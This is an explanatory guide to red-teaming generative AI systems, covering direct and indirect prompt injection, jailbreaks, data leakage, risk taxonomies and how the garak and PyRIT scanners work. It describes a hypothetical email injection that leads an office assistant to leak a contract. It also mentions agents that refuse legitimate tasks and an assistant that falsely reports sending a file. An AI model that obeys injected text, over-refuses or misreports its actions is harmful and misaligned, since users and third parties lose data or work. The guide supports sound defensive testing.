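# Using AI red-teaming tools to find security weaknesses in generative AI systems

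## What red teaming a generative AI system means

Red teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. A generative AI system is a language model together with the software around it, and most attacks on it consist of text. Testers send inputs that an attacker might send, record what the system does, and report cases where it leaked data or took an action that no authorized person had requested. Doing this by hand is slow, and since 2022 security teams have written software that automates much of it.

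### An office assistant and its parts

An employee might ask a fairly ordinary AI office assistant to summarise the morning's email and answer routine messages. The assistant would search the mailbox and shared documents, draft replies and send them.

The model is a program that continues text. The system prompt, or system instructions, is text that the developers place before everything else the model receives. It describes in plain language what the application is for and what it should avoid. Retrieved content is whatever the software fetches as it works, such as emails, attachments and web pages. Tools are functions like "search the mailbox" or "send a message". The model calls a tool by writing a request in a fixed format, and the software carries it out. Permissions determine which mailboxes, folders and tools the software can use on this employee's behalf.

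The software joins the system instructions, the employee's request and the retrieved emails into a single input, and the model writes an output. If the output calls a tool, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the input and sends it all back to the model. This can happen many times for one request. In its catalogue of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) describes an agent as a system that works in this loop. The office assistant is an agent, and it can change things outside the conversation.

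The assistant's attack surface consists of the places where an attacker can put text that the assistant will read. These include the chat box, the inbox, every shared document and any web page the assistant might open. An attacker can reach most of them without ever logging in.

### Injection, jailbreaks and leakage

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who uses the chat box to enter instructions intended to override the developers' own. For example, an employee might try to make the assistant print its system instructions or use a tool on a colleague's files.

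In indirect prompt injection, someone outside the company puts text addressed to the assistant in an email or document, and the assistant reads it and acts on it while working on an employee's legitimate request. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing chat and on test applications built on GPT-4. They already had email assistants in mind, since a program that can read mail, look up personal data and send mail can do everything needed to steal that data. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes almost the same case, in which a user asks an agent to answer the overnight email and one message leads it to share the user's bank statements with the sender.

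A jailbreak is a user's attempt to make a model produce content that its maker wants it to refuse, such as instructions for something dangerous. It breaks a rule about content, unlike prompt injection, which breaks a rule about whose instructions the model should follow. An employee could jailbreak the office assistant without accessing any files or mailboxes.

People in the field use the term "prompt injection" inconsistently. Willison (2024), a software developer, complained on his weblog that people often write "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, he also faulted an earlier edition of NIST's catalogue for treating jailbreaks as a subset of prompt injection. The 2025 edition covers both under a wider heading, direct prompting attacks. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes ranked lists of software risks, defines prompt injection even more loosely.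 According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP's 2026 list counts any input that alters the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend, whether or not the person typing meant harm. Two tools that both report a "prompt injection" score may therefore be counting different things.

Data leakage means that protected information reaches someone with no right to it. Injection is only one possible cause. If the assistant's search covers a folder that the company forgot to restrict, an innocent question about pay bands can return a salary file. This is a leak unless the person asking is allowed to see the file, as the payroll manager would be.

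OWASP's 2026 list ranks prompt injection first and data leakage second. Practitioners' opinion and the record of real incidents agree closely on leakage but not on injection, which OWASP concedes would not make the top ten by incident counts alone. OWASP attributes the low count to teams fighting injection hard, so that few clean cases reach a public database. That may well be true, but the count itself cannot confirm it, and OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that it had not yet seen attackers use the technique in significant numbers. The case for testing against injection rests more on how easily researchers can produce it than on a record of damage.

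### Why a model cannot keep instructions and data apart

Older software has a flaw that looks similar. Many websites keep their data in a database and query it in a language called SQL. If a site builds its query by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, the visitor can type SQL code and the database will execute it. Developers can prevent this by sending the command with blanks in it and supplying the visitor's text separately, so the database engine treats that text as data whatever it contains.

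NIST compares prompt injection to SQL injection because in both cases data and instructions travel in one channel. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, accepts the likeness but considers the comparison dangerous, thinking it encourages developers to expect the same kind of fix. A database engine processes commands differently from the values it stores. A language model receives one sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) and only predicts the next one. The system instructions, an employee's request and a stranger's email are all parts of that sequence.

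Developers of current chat models mark each passage of input with its role, such as system, user or tool output, and train the models to give some roles more authority than others. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether these markers work in several models. They trained small classifiers to recognise, from a model's internal activity, which role marker surrounded a passage, and held the wording constant so that the classifiers learned only from the markers. When wording and marker conflicted, the classifiers still identified text that sounded like a user as the user's, even when it was marked as outside content. On engineering practice, *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) concludes that delimiters, labels and written warnings help but do not create a hard security boundary.

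David C proposes a different comparison, with a confused deputy, security engineers' term for a component with privileges that someone without them can induce to act on their behalf. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C considers a language model "inherently confusable" and suggests estimating the potential damage by asking what an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools. For the office assistant, that attacker could be anyone, since anyone can send it an email.

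It is not settled whether prompt injection can ever be fully fixed. OpenAI called it a "hard, open problem" in November 2025, and said a month later that such attacks on AI browsers may never be fully solved (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*). David C thinks the same is very possible for prompt injection in general. If so, a red team cannot confirm that the vulnerability is gone, but it can measure how often attacks get through a particular system and how far they get.

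### From war games to network scanners

The term "red team" dates from US war games of the 1960s, in which a red team played the Communist side and a blue team played the West. The US military later used the method to test its own security. In 1984 the Navy set up a unit, Red Cell, to stage attacks on its bases. In June 1997 the National Security Agency acted as the red team in Eligible Receiver 97, an unannounced Defense Department exercise that included mock cyber attacks.

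Computer security adopted the term and most of its meaning. NIST's glossary entry *red team* defines it as a group that is authorised to emulate an adversary's attack and then shows the impact of the successful attacks and what works for the defenders. A penetration test is similar, an authorised simulated attack on specified systems with a specified goal. Penetration testers start with inside information about the target in a white-box test and almost none in a black-box test. The same distinction applies to AI, where white-box means having the model's internal parameters. A company testing its own office assistant is usually in between, because it knows the system instructions and the tools but rents the model.

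Penetration testers also automated the dull part of their work early. Nmap, a network scanner from 1997, sends packets to the machines on a network and uses the replies to identify which computers and services are there. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) modeled *garak*, one of the first scanners for language models, on Nmap. Garak sends prompts instead of packets and checks the replies for signs of failure.

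### Exploring and measuring

Red teaming a generative AI system means looking for failures that nobody has listed yet, whereas benchmarking means giving every model the same fixed set of questions and comparing the scores. NVIDIA's *Defining LLM Red Teaming* distinguishes the two by novelty. A benchmark must be repeatable to be useful, but red teamers have little reason to look for the same weakness again once they have found it.

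Red teaming and benchmarks also support different conclusions. One successful attack shows that a failure is possible, even if many other attempts failed. A perfect benchmark score shows much less, because developers can patch a model against public test prompts or include them in its training, though a low score still indicates a weakness. Derczynski and colleagues add that security benchmarks become outdated faster than most, because attackers look for ways around whatever defenders have learned to block, and defenders are tempted to optimize for the score.

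The dozens of practitioners interviewed for NVIDIA's account described red teaming as manual, creative work, with automation useful mainly for giving the human tester ideas, which fits poorly with the idea of a red-teaming tool. Strictly speaking, a scanner that replays a stored collection of prompts is closer to a benchmark. NVIDIA more or less acknowledges this when it explains that it saves an exploit after someone has found it and uses garak to test other models for the same mistake. Replaying old attacks is worth doing because old mistakes come back, but products labeled "red teaming" differ a great deal in how much they explore for new attacks.

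### What is different about a language model

Conventional software mostly behaves the same way each time it runs. Microsoft reported in February 2024 that, in its own red team's experience, generative AI systems do not. The model can produce different outputs from identical input, the software around it can call a different tool, and a small change in wording can change the result. If an attack works one time in twenty, a red team that tries it once has a 95 percent chance of missing it, and still has about a 60 percent chance of missing it after ten independent attempts.

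The system under test also changes. Derczynski and colleagues point out that suppliers update models while they are in service, sometimes from one day to the next. An attack that worked last week may fail today, or one that failed may now work, for reasons the tester cannot see. In *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) warn that a success rate applies to the session that produced it and may not reproduce. They call for repeated testing, especially when the application's structure changes. For the office assistant, a new tool or a rewritten system prompt would be reason enough to test again.

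Attacking a database takes some knowledge of databases, but attacking a language model takes internet access and a decent command of English or another language the model handles, so more people can do it. Testing also can't be exhaustive in the way that a network scan of all 65,535 ports on a machine can, because nobody can try every way of phrasing a request. David C makes the same point about filters that block known bad phrases, since an attacker can always find another wording.

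### A short timeline

- 2022: The term "prompt injection" came into use. Microsoft's AI Red Team began testing generative AI systems with one-off scripts, having found that Counterfit, its 2021 tool for older kinds of machine learning, did not suit them.
- 2023: Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection in February. The first version of garak appeared the same year.
- 2024: In February Microsoft released PyRIT, a toolkit that had grown out of the 2022 scripts. Microsoft reported that in one exercise on a Copilot assistant its team had generated several thousand malicious prompts and evaluated the replies in hours instead of weeks.
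- 2025: Attention moved to agents. In December the OWASP GenAI Security Project published a separate top ten for applications that use tools and act on their own. The same month OpenAI reported that its internal testing of the agent in its Atlas browser was turning up new attack strategies before they appeared in the wild.
- 2026: OWASP's August list moved "excessive agency", meaning more tools, permissions or autonomy than the job needs, from sixth place to third. In September the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced an expanded directory of security products, with a section for AI and agentic red teaming.

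## How security failures differ from content-safety failures

Red-teaming tools look for two kinds of failure. A content-safety failure is output that is harmful or forbidden in itself, whoever asked for it. A security failure is a breach of the security policy, the owner's rules for who may see what and who may authorise which action. The office assistant can fail either way, and a test built for one kind of failure often misses the other.

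### Two tests of the office assistant

In the first test, a tester logs in as an employee and uses a jailbreak to ask for an abusive message about a colleague. The assistant writes it and shows it on the screen.

In the second, the tester sends the company an email from an outside address, containing text addressed to the assistant. When an employee later asks for the usual summary of the morning's mail, the assistant reads the email, fetches a confidential contract from the shared documents and sends the contract to the outside address with a polite covering note. It also gives the employee a good summary of the mail.

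In the first test the attacker is the user, while in the second the attacker is a stranger with no account and the user has done nothing wrong. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to train agents against injection, also separates jailbreaks from indirect injections by who controls the input. Security failures don't always involve a stranger, though. An employee could target the contract by direct injection, and the leak from the unrestricted salary folder involved no attacker.

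The harm also falls on different people. An abusive message embarrasses the company and, if anyone passes it on, hurts the colleague. The leaked contract harms the company and the other party, who may never have heard of the assistant.

A content-safety failure breaks a content policy, which the model's maker usually writes. A rule against abuse is much the same wherever the model is used. A data leak is a security failure, and it breaks a rule specific to one company, such as who may read a particular folder. A tool maker can write one test for abusive language and ship it to every customer, but it can't test for leaks until someone specifies which documents are private and who may have them.

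A person or a classifier can judge the abusive message case by reading the reply. In the contract case, the reply may not show whether the file was sent, so the tester has to check the outgoing mail. The assistant might say it has sent the file when it never called the email tool, or it might send the file and not mention it.

Many applications pass the model's output through a content filter, a classifier that scores text for things like hate, threats and sexual material and blocks whatever scores too high. The abusive message would probably be blocked. The covering note and contract would not, because the note is polite and the contract is ordinary business prose. Some red-teaming tools can use the same filters as judges. PyRIT, for example, can score replies with the content filters in Microsoft's Azure cloud service, and with no other judge it would record the second test as a pass. A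 filter that searches for sensitive data might catch a message full of bank details. But whether the contract may go to this address depends on who the recipient is and who asked for it, and neither can be determined from the text of the message.

Exactly the same note and attachment would be acceptable if the outside address belonged to the company's solicitors and the employee had asked the assistant to send them the contract. Sending a contract to a stranger would also be acceptable if the assistant worked for a town council that publishes all its contracts. Content rules vary between deployments as well, since a tool for crime novelists may allow dialogue that a school's tutoring program would not. But a tester who knows the content policy can usually apply it just by reading the output, while a tester who knows the security policy still has to find out who asked, who received the data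 and where it came from.

### Why refusal is only half a repair for injection

When someone asks for abuse, the assistant can refuse and leave it there. The harmful request was the whole task, so refusing costs nobody anything they were entitled to. (Refusing harmless requests by mistake is a separate problem.)

An indirect injection reaches an agent while it is doing a legitimate task for a user. For each attacked run, He et al. record whether the agent carried out the attacker's task and whether it finished the user's, which gives four possible results.

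| Attacker's task | User's task | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | The contract leaks and the employee gets the summary |
| 1 | 0 | The contract leaks and no summary arrives |
| 0 | 0 | The assistant stops, so nothing leaks and no summary arrives |
| 0 | 1 | Nothing leaks and the employee gets the summary |

Only the last row is a full success, and a refusal leads to the outcome in the third row. The first row is arguably worse in practice than the second, because the employee has no reason to suspect anything.

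The assistant can't always get from the third row to the fourth by discarding the suspicious email, because the user may need what is in it. For example, a supplier's genuine invoice might arrive with a hostile instruction further down the thread. The employee still wants the amount and the due date, so the assistant has to use the invoice while ignoring the instruction.

Refusal also lets the attacker partly succeed. If one hostile email can stop the summary, anyone who knows the company's email address can stop it every morning.

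Training can push an agent towards this behaviour. He and colleagues point out that the standard reinforcement-learning defence gives the whole run a single score, which doesn't show which step went wrong. Agents trained on that score may start to abort or refuse whenever outside data looks suspicious. A red-team report that counted only leaks would list such an agent as fixed.

When an employee types an instruction to fetch a colleague's files, the user and the attacker are the same person again, and the model should refuse. But refusal is a weak defence, because the model has to recognise the attack every time. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP advises assuming that attackers will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary, and limiting what the model can do and where its output can go. Respan, a company that sells AI testing software, gives an example from the 2026 list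 of an extension that only needs to read a mailbox but can also send from it. Removing its ability to send prevents leaks by that route even when the injection works.

The office assistant needs to send mail, so its developers would need a narrower fix, such as having ordinary code check the recipient and the attachment before the assistant sends anything. That fix would not prevent the abusive message, which the model can write without any tools, and training the model to refuse abuse would leave the mailbox just as exposed.

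### Whether a failure needs a stated policy

Derczynski and colleagues go further than most in tying failure to policy, writing in their paper on garak that "if no policy exists for the model, there is no failure mode". They build on a definition by Wallace and others, in which an attack arises from a conflict among the intentions of the application's builder, the intentions of its user and the output of outside tools. Identifying such a conflict requires knowing what the builder intended. They say that getting nasty text out of a model with no policy may be "bad form" but isn't a security issue.

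This is convincing for a bare model that someone has downloaded to experiment with, but less so for a working application. A company that never wrote a policy for its assistant still has access settings on its folders, duties under privacy law and promises in its contracts. Emailing the salary file to a stranger would breach several of these. Derczynski and colleagues partly allow for this by accepting explicit knowledge of the builder's intentions in place of a document. In practice, it is best for the tester to write the rules down before testing, because otherwise the owner can dismiss any awkward finding by saying the system was supposed to do that.

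Research on agents has moved in a similar direction. Srivastava and colleagues highlight work that tests whether a model under attack follows the rules of its own application, whereas older tests checked for harms that would be unacceptable in any application. They also describe defences that monitor an agent's reasoning and actions as well as its outputs.

Microsoft nevertheless looks for both kinds of failure in the same exercise. Its red team found that testing conventional software mostly meant looking for security failures, but generative AI systems also carry what the company calls responsible AI risks, from unfair content to inaccurate answers. Part of the reason for combining them is that testers must try many strategies, several times each, for every type of harm and every type of input, and PyRIT's prompt templates let them cover security and responsible AI categories in a single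 run.

Other toolmakers do the same. The first version of garak had probes for both ethnic slurs and data theft. *BLACKICE* (Kaplan, Warnecke and Archibald, 2025) describes the software company Databricks' bundle of 14 open-source tools, which covers both areas.

Using the same tool for content-safety and security tests makes sense, since both consist of sending text and recording the response. A combined score is harder to justify because it can hide security failures. An assistant that passes all 95 content tests in a run but fails all 5 leakage tests still has a combined pass rate of 95 per cent.

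### Cases that blur the line

Garak includes a probe that prompts the target model to write malware. If the office assistant complies, it breaks a content policy, and the likely victim is someone outside the company whom the user means to attack. Refusing the request fully prevents this failure. For a security firm that uses a model to study malware, the same output might not be a failure at all. But if the software around the model runs the code it writes, the company's own machines are at risk, and the main evidence is what happened on them. Garak does not test for this, because Derczynski and colleagues exclude code execution and weak access controls from its scope.

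Malware and code with accidental security holes are both text that a model can output, but they are different problems. OWASP's 2026 list puts insecure code from AI assistants under improper output handling, which means using a model's output downstream without checking it.

**Invented packages.** Programmers build on packages, ready-made code that they download by name from public registries. Models sometimes recommend a package that doesn't exist. An attacker who learns the invented name can register it and upload malicious code under it, and the next programmer who follows the recommendation installs that code. The attacker never has to send the assistant anything. A content filter would pass the reply because it looks helpful and no instruction was overridden. Garak's detector checks package names against registries such as PyPI, the main one for Python. But once an attacker has registered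 the name, the package exists and the recommendation looks sound. Checking against a list of approved packages would be safer.

Testers often try to make a model recite its system instructions. How much a leak matters depends on what the instructions contain, however dramatic it looks. An attacker gains almost nothing by learning that an office assistant was told to be brief and polite, but gets the password to the payroll database if a developer has pasted it into the instructions.

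OWASP used to call this risk "system prompt leakage". The 2026 edition renamed it "hidden context exposure" and widened it to cover everything the application shows the model but not the user, such as tool descriptions. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) by Invicti, which makes application-security software, severity ranges from informational to critical, and exposure mostly matters because it helps with other attacks. For example, an attacker who knows which tools exist can aim an injection at them. OWASP tells developers to assume that outsiders can discover hidden context and to treat nothing in it as secret. The fix for the payroll password is to remove it from the instructions and change it, because training the model not to reveal it would still leave it where outsiders could find it.

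**Training data.** Models can repeat passages from their training data, and garak has probes that try to make them do so. A paragraph from a famous novel may raise a copyright question but reveals nothing private, whereas a private individual's home address could be a data leak, and the person harmed may never have used the system. Models also make up plausible addresses, so the tester needs to confirm that the details are real and came from the training data. If the leak is confirmed, a company that rents its model can filter the output but can't remove the passage from the model.

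Developers often put safeguards against prompt injection in the system instructions, but IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* notes that attackers can get past many of them by jailbreaking the model. The jailbreak is then only the first step of the attack. A tool that stops when the model agrees to ignore its rules will report a content failure, even though the reply may contain nothing offensive. If the tester continues, the assistant may leak a contract, or it may fail to because the employee's account it uses has no access to the file. These outcomes deserve very different severity ratings, so a useful report describes the whole sequence and rates it by its outcome.

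### How OWASP, MITRE ATLAS and NIST sort the risks

Security teams usually file a finding under a public classification so that other teams, auditors and customers can recognise it. The three most common classifications sort findings by different criteria.

OWASP's Top 10 for language-model applications is a ranked list of risks. The current edition, published in August 2026, has these entries:

1. Prompt injection, in OWASP's broad sense.
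2. Sensitive information disclosure: OWASP's name for data leakage.
3. Excessive agency: more power to act than the job needs.
4. Supply chain: compromised models, training data or platforms that came from somewhere else.
5. Data and model poisoning: tampering with the data that a system learns from or retrieves.
6. Unbounded consumption: uncontrolled use that runs up costs, disrupts the service or lets someone copy the model.
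7. Misinformation: wrong output that is credible enough for a person or a program to act on.
8. Hidden context exposure: disclosure of instructions and other material that the application keeps from users.
9. Vector and embedding weaknesses: flaws in the similarity search that selects what the model reads.
10. Improper output handling: passing the model's output to other software without checking it.

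Respan reports that OWASP's ranking gave three quarters of the weight to a vote of practitioners and one quarter to real incidents. OWASP collected 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The vote and the incident data differed most on misinformation, which was near the bottom in the vote and near the top in the incidents. The ranking is a reasonable guide to what the field worries about, but a company can't use it to decide which of its own findings to fix first.

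MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of what attackers do to AI systems. It borrows its structure from ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue for conventional computer attacks. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* defines tactics as the attacker's goals at each stage and techniques as the methods for reaching them. In November 2025 ATLAS had 16 tactics and 84 numbered techniques. It has grown since, and many of the newer techniques concern agents.

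MITRE ATLAS suits a finding with several steps. The leaked contract starts with *Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application* (T0093), in which an attacker plants text through a channel such as email for an AI system to read later. Indirect prompt injection (T0051) comes next. The last step matches *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation* (T0086), in which an agent's legitimate tool carries data out in what looks like a normal action. MITRE lists sending an email as an example.

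Derczynski and colleagues found the 2024 edition of NIST's catalogue more useful for analysing risk than for testing. The 2025 edition groups attacks on generative AI under four attacker objectives. Three are close to the traditional concerns of computer security: making a system unavailable, making it behave wrongly (an integrity violation) and compromising privacy. The fourth, misuse enablement, means getting around the limits a model's owner has set on its use, and it covers most jailbreaks for harmful content.

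The table shows how four of the assistant's failures are classified under each scheme. The ATLAS numbers for jailbreaks and extracting system instructions follow Kaplan and colleagues' mapping.

| Finding | OWASP 2026 | MITRE ATLAS | NIST 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee jailbreaks the assistant into writing abuse | Prompt injection | Jailbreak (T0054) | Direct prompting attack, misuse enablement |
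| A stranger's email makes it send out the contract | Prompt injection, information disclosure and possibly excessive agency | T0093, then T0051, then T0086 | Indirect prompt injection, privacy compromise |
| An employee makes it recite its system instructions | Hidden context exposure | System-prompt extraction (T0056) | Direct prompting attack, privacy compromise |
| An innocent question brings up the salary file | Information disclosure | No obvious place, as there is no attacker | No obvious place, for the same reason |

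OWASP's definition of prompt injection covers both the abusive message and the stolen contract, and its list has no separate entry for harmful content. A team that classifies failures by cause will therefore put the two tests from the start of this section under one heading. ATLAS has a separate entry for jailbreaks, but the categories overlap because its prompt injection entry, T0051, as PromptRiskDB reproduces it, also covers direct injection to produce harmful content. NIST separates the two tests most clearly because it classifies attacks by the attacker's goal. Both ATLAS and NIST classify attacks, so neither has an obvious category for an accident like the salary file.

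These choices change what a reader takes from a report. A report might contain ten findings: six contracts sent to strangers after hostile emails, three abusive messages and one leaked salary file. Grouped by cause under OWASP, they are nine prompt injections and one disclosure, and a manager might buy an injection filter. Grouped by consequence, they are seven disclosures and three pieces of harmful text, and the manager is more likely to ask why the assistant can email contracts to strangers. Garak can group its results by OWASP's list or by other schemes. Derczynski and colleagues warn that the grouping changes both the top-level results and where failures seem to concentrate, and they advise choosing a taxonomy that suits the target.

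People are also tempted to treat a list of ten risks as a checklist. Respan points out that a tester who can only converse with an application can't properly test for supply-chain problems or poisoned data, because that requires access to the systems that build it. The report should mark any untested category as untested. Some findings may not belong on this list at all, because OWASP now uses it for models as components of applications and covers agents that call tools and keep memories in a separate agentic list. The office assistant falls under both lists, which OWASP advises reading together.

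OWASP's numbering also changed between editions. LLM06 meant excessive agency in 2025 and means unbounded consumption in 2026, so a finding labelled "LLM06" is ambiguous without a year. DeepStrike, a penetration-testing company, found in November 2026 that OWASP's main web page for the list still showed the 2025 entries. The 2026 edition makes translation between frameworks easier with an appendix that maps its ten risks to nine other frameworks, including ATLAS, and gives the version of each.

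## How scanners and red-teaming toolkits are built

Garak, PyRIT and most of their competitors share one basic design. Each has a source of test inputs, a connection to the target, a judge that decides whether a test succeeded, a log of inputs and outputs, and some form of report. A controlling program runs these parts in order. Developers give the parts different names, which makes the similarity harder to see.

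### One harmless test from start to finish

Suppose the office assistant's developers want to know whether it reveals its system instructions. They set up a test copy and add to its instructions a made-up reference code and a rule never to include that code in a reply. Security engineers call a planted value like this a canary. The code doesn't give access to anything, so leaking it does no damage.

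The tool picks a test input from its collection, perhaps just a polite request for the code. The connection logs in to the assistant, sends the input in the format the assistant accepts and waits for the reply. The tool writes the input, the reply and its own settings to the log. The judge searches the reply for the code and records a failure if the code is there. The tool then repeats this with the remaining inputs and produces a report with the number of failures and the inputs that caused them.

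Judging is easier here than in most tests because the developers know exactly which characters to look for, but it can still go wrong. The assistant might print the code with a hyphen in the middle, which a plain text search would miss. If the test question contained the code, the assistant might repeat it without revealing anything. If the login expires halfway through the run, the assistant returns empty replies. These don't contain the code, so a tool that doesn't check for empty replies would count every remaining test as a pass.

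According to NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, garak comes with two dummy targets, one that returns empty output and one that repeats the prompt back. Running a new test against both shows how the judge handles these responses. The developers should also remove the secrecy rule from the test copy and ask for the code openly, to check that the tool can detect a leak.

With a full log, testers can rescore old replies using a better judge without querying the assistant again, or check whether a surprising result was real. The log also contains anything the assistant leaked. This doesn't matter if the leak is a planted code, but if a test extracts real customer records, the log holds copies of them and needs the same protection as the originals.

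The table gives garak's and PyRIT's names for the parts.

| Part | Garak | PyRIT |
|---|---|---|
| Source of test inputs | Probes | Datasets |
| Changes to an input before sending | Buffs | Converters |
| Connection to the system under test | Generator | Target |
| Judge | Detector | Scorer |
| Component that runs the test | Harness | Attack (formerly orchestrator, then executor) |
| Log | Report file and hit log | Memory |

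### Garak

Garak is a command-line program that needs little setup. The user names a target, and by default garak runs all its active probes against it and judges the replies with the detectors recommended for each probe. Version 0.18.0 has more than 190 probes.

A generator is anything that produces text when given text. It can be a model on the tester's laptop, a commercial model reached over the internet, or the web interface of a finished application, which the tester describes in a short configuration file. Derczynski and colleagues point out that a generator need not contain a language model.

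Each probe tests for one kind of weakness and can send thousands of prompts in a run. Derczynski and colleagues compare the collection to Metasploit, a public library of exploits for conventional software, because anyone who learns of a new attack can add it as a probe. The office assistant's developers could write a small probe for their planted code and a detector that searches for it.

Buffs change a prompt before garak sends it, for instance by paraphrasing, encoding or lowercasing it, or by translating it into another language and back. This resembles fuzzing, in which testers feed a program many slightly altered inputs to see whether any break it. Buffs make a scan much bigger, since each one can return several versions of every prompt. With three versions of each of 100 prompts, and five replies to each version, the target has to produce 1,500 replies.

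Some detectors search for keywords, and others are trained classifiers, which garak uses for problems such as toxic language. The keyword detectors for one well-known family of jailbreaks look for phrases, typical of successful attacks, stating that the model has dropped its rules. They would flag a reply that contains such a phrase but nothing harmful, and miss a harmful reply that lacks the phrase. Derczynski and colleagues concede that keyword detectors, like old antivirus signatures, recognise only the specific issue they were written for. They also warn that a detector's accuracy can change from one target model to the next, so measuring it properly may mean labelling replies from each model by hand.

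The harness connects these parts. By default, it loads one probe at a time and runs the detectors listed in that probe on the model's replies.

#### What a scan leaves behind

While garak runs, it prints a line for each pairing of probe and detector, ending in a figure such as 840/840. The first number is how many replies seemed fine and the second is the total, so 840/840 is a perfect score for the target. Other tools report an attack success rate, where a lower figure is better for the target. Garak asks for five replies to each prompt by default, so without buffs 840 replies come from 168 prompts.

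A completed scan also produces several files:

- `garak.log` holds errors and debugging information, and carries on from one run to the next.
- The report file is new for each run and has one record per line. A record contains the prompt, the probe and its settings, the target's replies and the detectors' results. Garak records each attempt when the replies arrive and again after judging them.
- The hit log contains only the attempts that a detector counted as failures of the target.
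- An HTML page summarises the run. It groups the probes under OWASP's list or another scheme and puts the ones that succeeded most often at the top.

A manager will probably read only the HTML page. Whoever has to fix a problem needs the hit log to check whether the assistant leaked anything or only used a suspicious word. The hit log doesn't include failures that the detectors missed, so finding those means reading a sample of the full report file.

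#### Which probes concern security

NVIDIA groups the probes by the weakness they look for, and a default scan tests for both security and content problems. The right-hand column below shows whether a failure in each group would breach a security policy or a content policy.

| NVIDIA's group | What the probes try to find | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Planted or disguised instructions that the target follows | Security |
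| Data leakage | Training text, personal details or system instructions in replies | Security, if the material is real and protected |
| Attacks on downstream systems | Output that could harm a browser, a terminal or other software that receives it | Security |
| Jailbreaks | Ways of getting the model to drop its content rules | Content |
| Harmful content | Toxic language, slurs and requests for malware | Content |
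| Misinformation and hallucination | False claims and invented software packages | Content, except for the packages |
| Agents and multimodal | Weaknesses in agents, and attacks through images or sound | Depends on the probe |

A company worried about the office assistant's mailbox could skip most of the content groups. Garak lets users choose probes by name or by tag, including tags for OWASP's categories. OWASP has renumbered its list, so users should check which edition the tags follow.

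A newer model can do worse on these tests. NVIDIA's documentation compares one of OpenAI's small GPT-3 models with ChatGPT on probes that hide instructions in various text encodings. The older model failed on only two encodings, and ChatGPT was much more susceptible, probably because a model has to be able to decode an instruction before it can obey it.

Garak scores are a poor way to compare two companies. Derczynski and colleagues call it "pointless" to treat the results as a benchmark, because users configure each run differently. The scores are more useful for testing one application before and after a change, with the same garak version, probes and settings.

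*AVISE* (Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi, 2026) criticises garak for relying heavily on fixed sets of attacks and for being hard to customise. It repeats these criticisms from earlier reviews without testing them. The first is partly out of date, because garak now has probes that adapt to the target's replies. But its detectors still mostly check replies, so they would miss a planted code that the assistant emailed out.

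### PyRIT

PyRIT started as a kit for people who build their own tests. Microsoft compares PyRIT's components to Lego bricks. A tester can reuse the prompts from one attack in another, swap one judge for another, or leave a component out.

Datasets hold what the tester wants to look for, either as finished prompts or as templates with blanks. Converters then rewrite the prompts, and a tester can apply several converters in sequence. They are roughly equivalent to garak's buffs but can also change the medium, for example by turning a text prompt into a Word document or laying it over an image.

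PyRIT calls anything it can send a prompt to a target, even if it isn't the system under test. This makes indirect prompt injection fairly simple to set up. To test the office assistant, PyRIT would leave an email containing the injected prompt in a test mailbox, which is one target. It would then ask the assistant, a second target, to summarise the morning's mail. Microsoft's example uses a cloud storage account in place of the mailbox. Microsoft's *Executor* describes a ready-made workflow that does the same with web pages and PDFs.

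Scorers give the attack feedback, such as whether a filter blocked the prompt or whether the attack reached its objective. A prompt can get past the filter without reaching the objective, because the assistant may still refuse or answer without revealing anything. The score can be true or false, a point on a scale or a category, and it can come from a language model, Microsoft's content filters or the tester's own code. A short script would be enough to check for the planted reference code.

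PyRIT's memory is a database of conversations, scores and results, stored in a local file or in Microsoft's cloud. PyRIT needs it during the test as well as afterwards, because it has to resend the earlier messages when it continues a conversation with a model, and it has to keep a record of where it put any files during a test.

The PyRIT component that ties the rest together has been renamed repeatedly, so tutorials from 2024 use names that no longer exist. *PyRIT* (2024), Microsoft's paper on the toolkit, calls it an orchestrator. Microsoft's later documentation calls it an executor and treats attacks as one kind of executor, alongside prompt generators, workflows and benchmarks. The current documentation mostly says "attacks". According to Rubinlake's *PyRIT Valuta*, version 1.0 of July 2026 also renamed "strategies" to "techniques".

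Executors check their settings, prepare the test, run it and clean up. The clean-up happens even if the test crashes. For the office assistant, clean-up would be the natural time to delete the planted email, which could otherwise affect the next test.

### One message or a whole conversation

In a single-turn attack, PyRIT sends a prompt, scores the reply and stops. A multi-turn attack needs a second language model to act as the attacker. The tester gives this model an objective, such as obtaining the planted code. The attacker model writes a message, the target replies and the scorer judges the reply. If the attack has not succeeded, the attacker model writes another message based on the reply. This continues until the scorer reports success or the conversation reaches a set number of turns.

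A single-message test ends if the assistant refuses to give the code. In a multi-turn test, the refusal may reveal that a code exists and that some rule protects it, and the attacker model can use this in its next message. Microsoft says multi-turn attacks tend to be better at eliciting harmful output when the target keeps track of the conversation. They are also closer to what a persistent person would do.

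Multi-turn attacks cost more to run, though. A ten-turn conversation can take thirty model calls (ten each for the attacker model, the target and a judge model), compared with two for a single message. Multi-turn attacks are also harder to repeat, because the attacker model may write something different next time. A fixed prompt is therefore better for checking that a repair has removed a known weakness.

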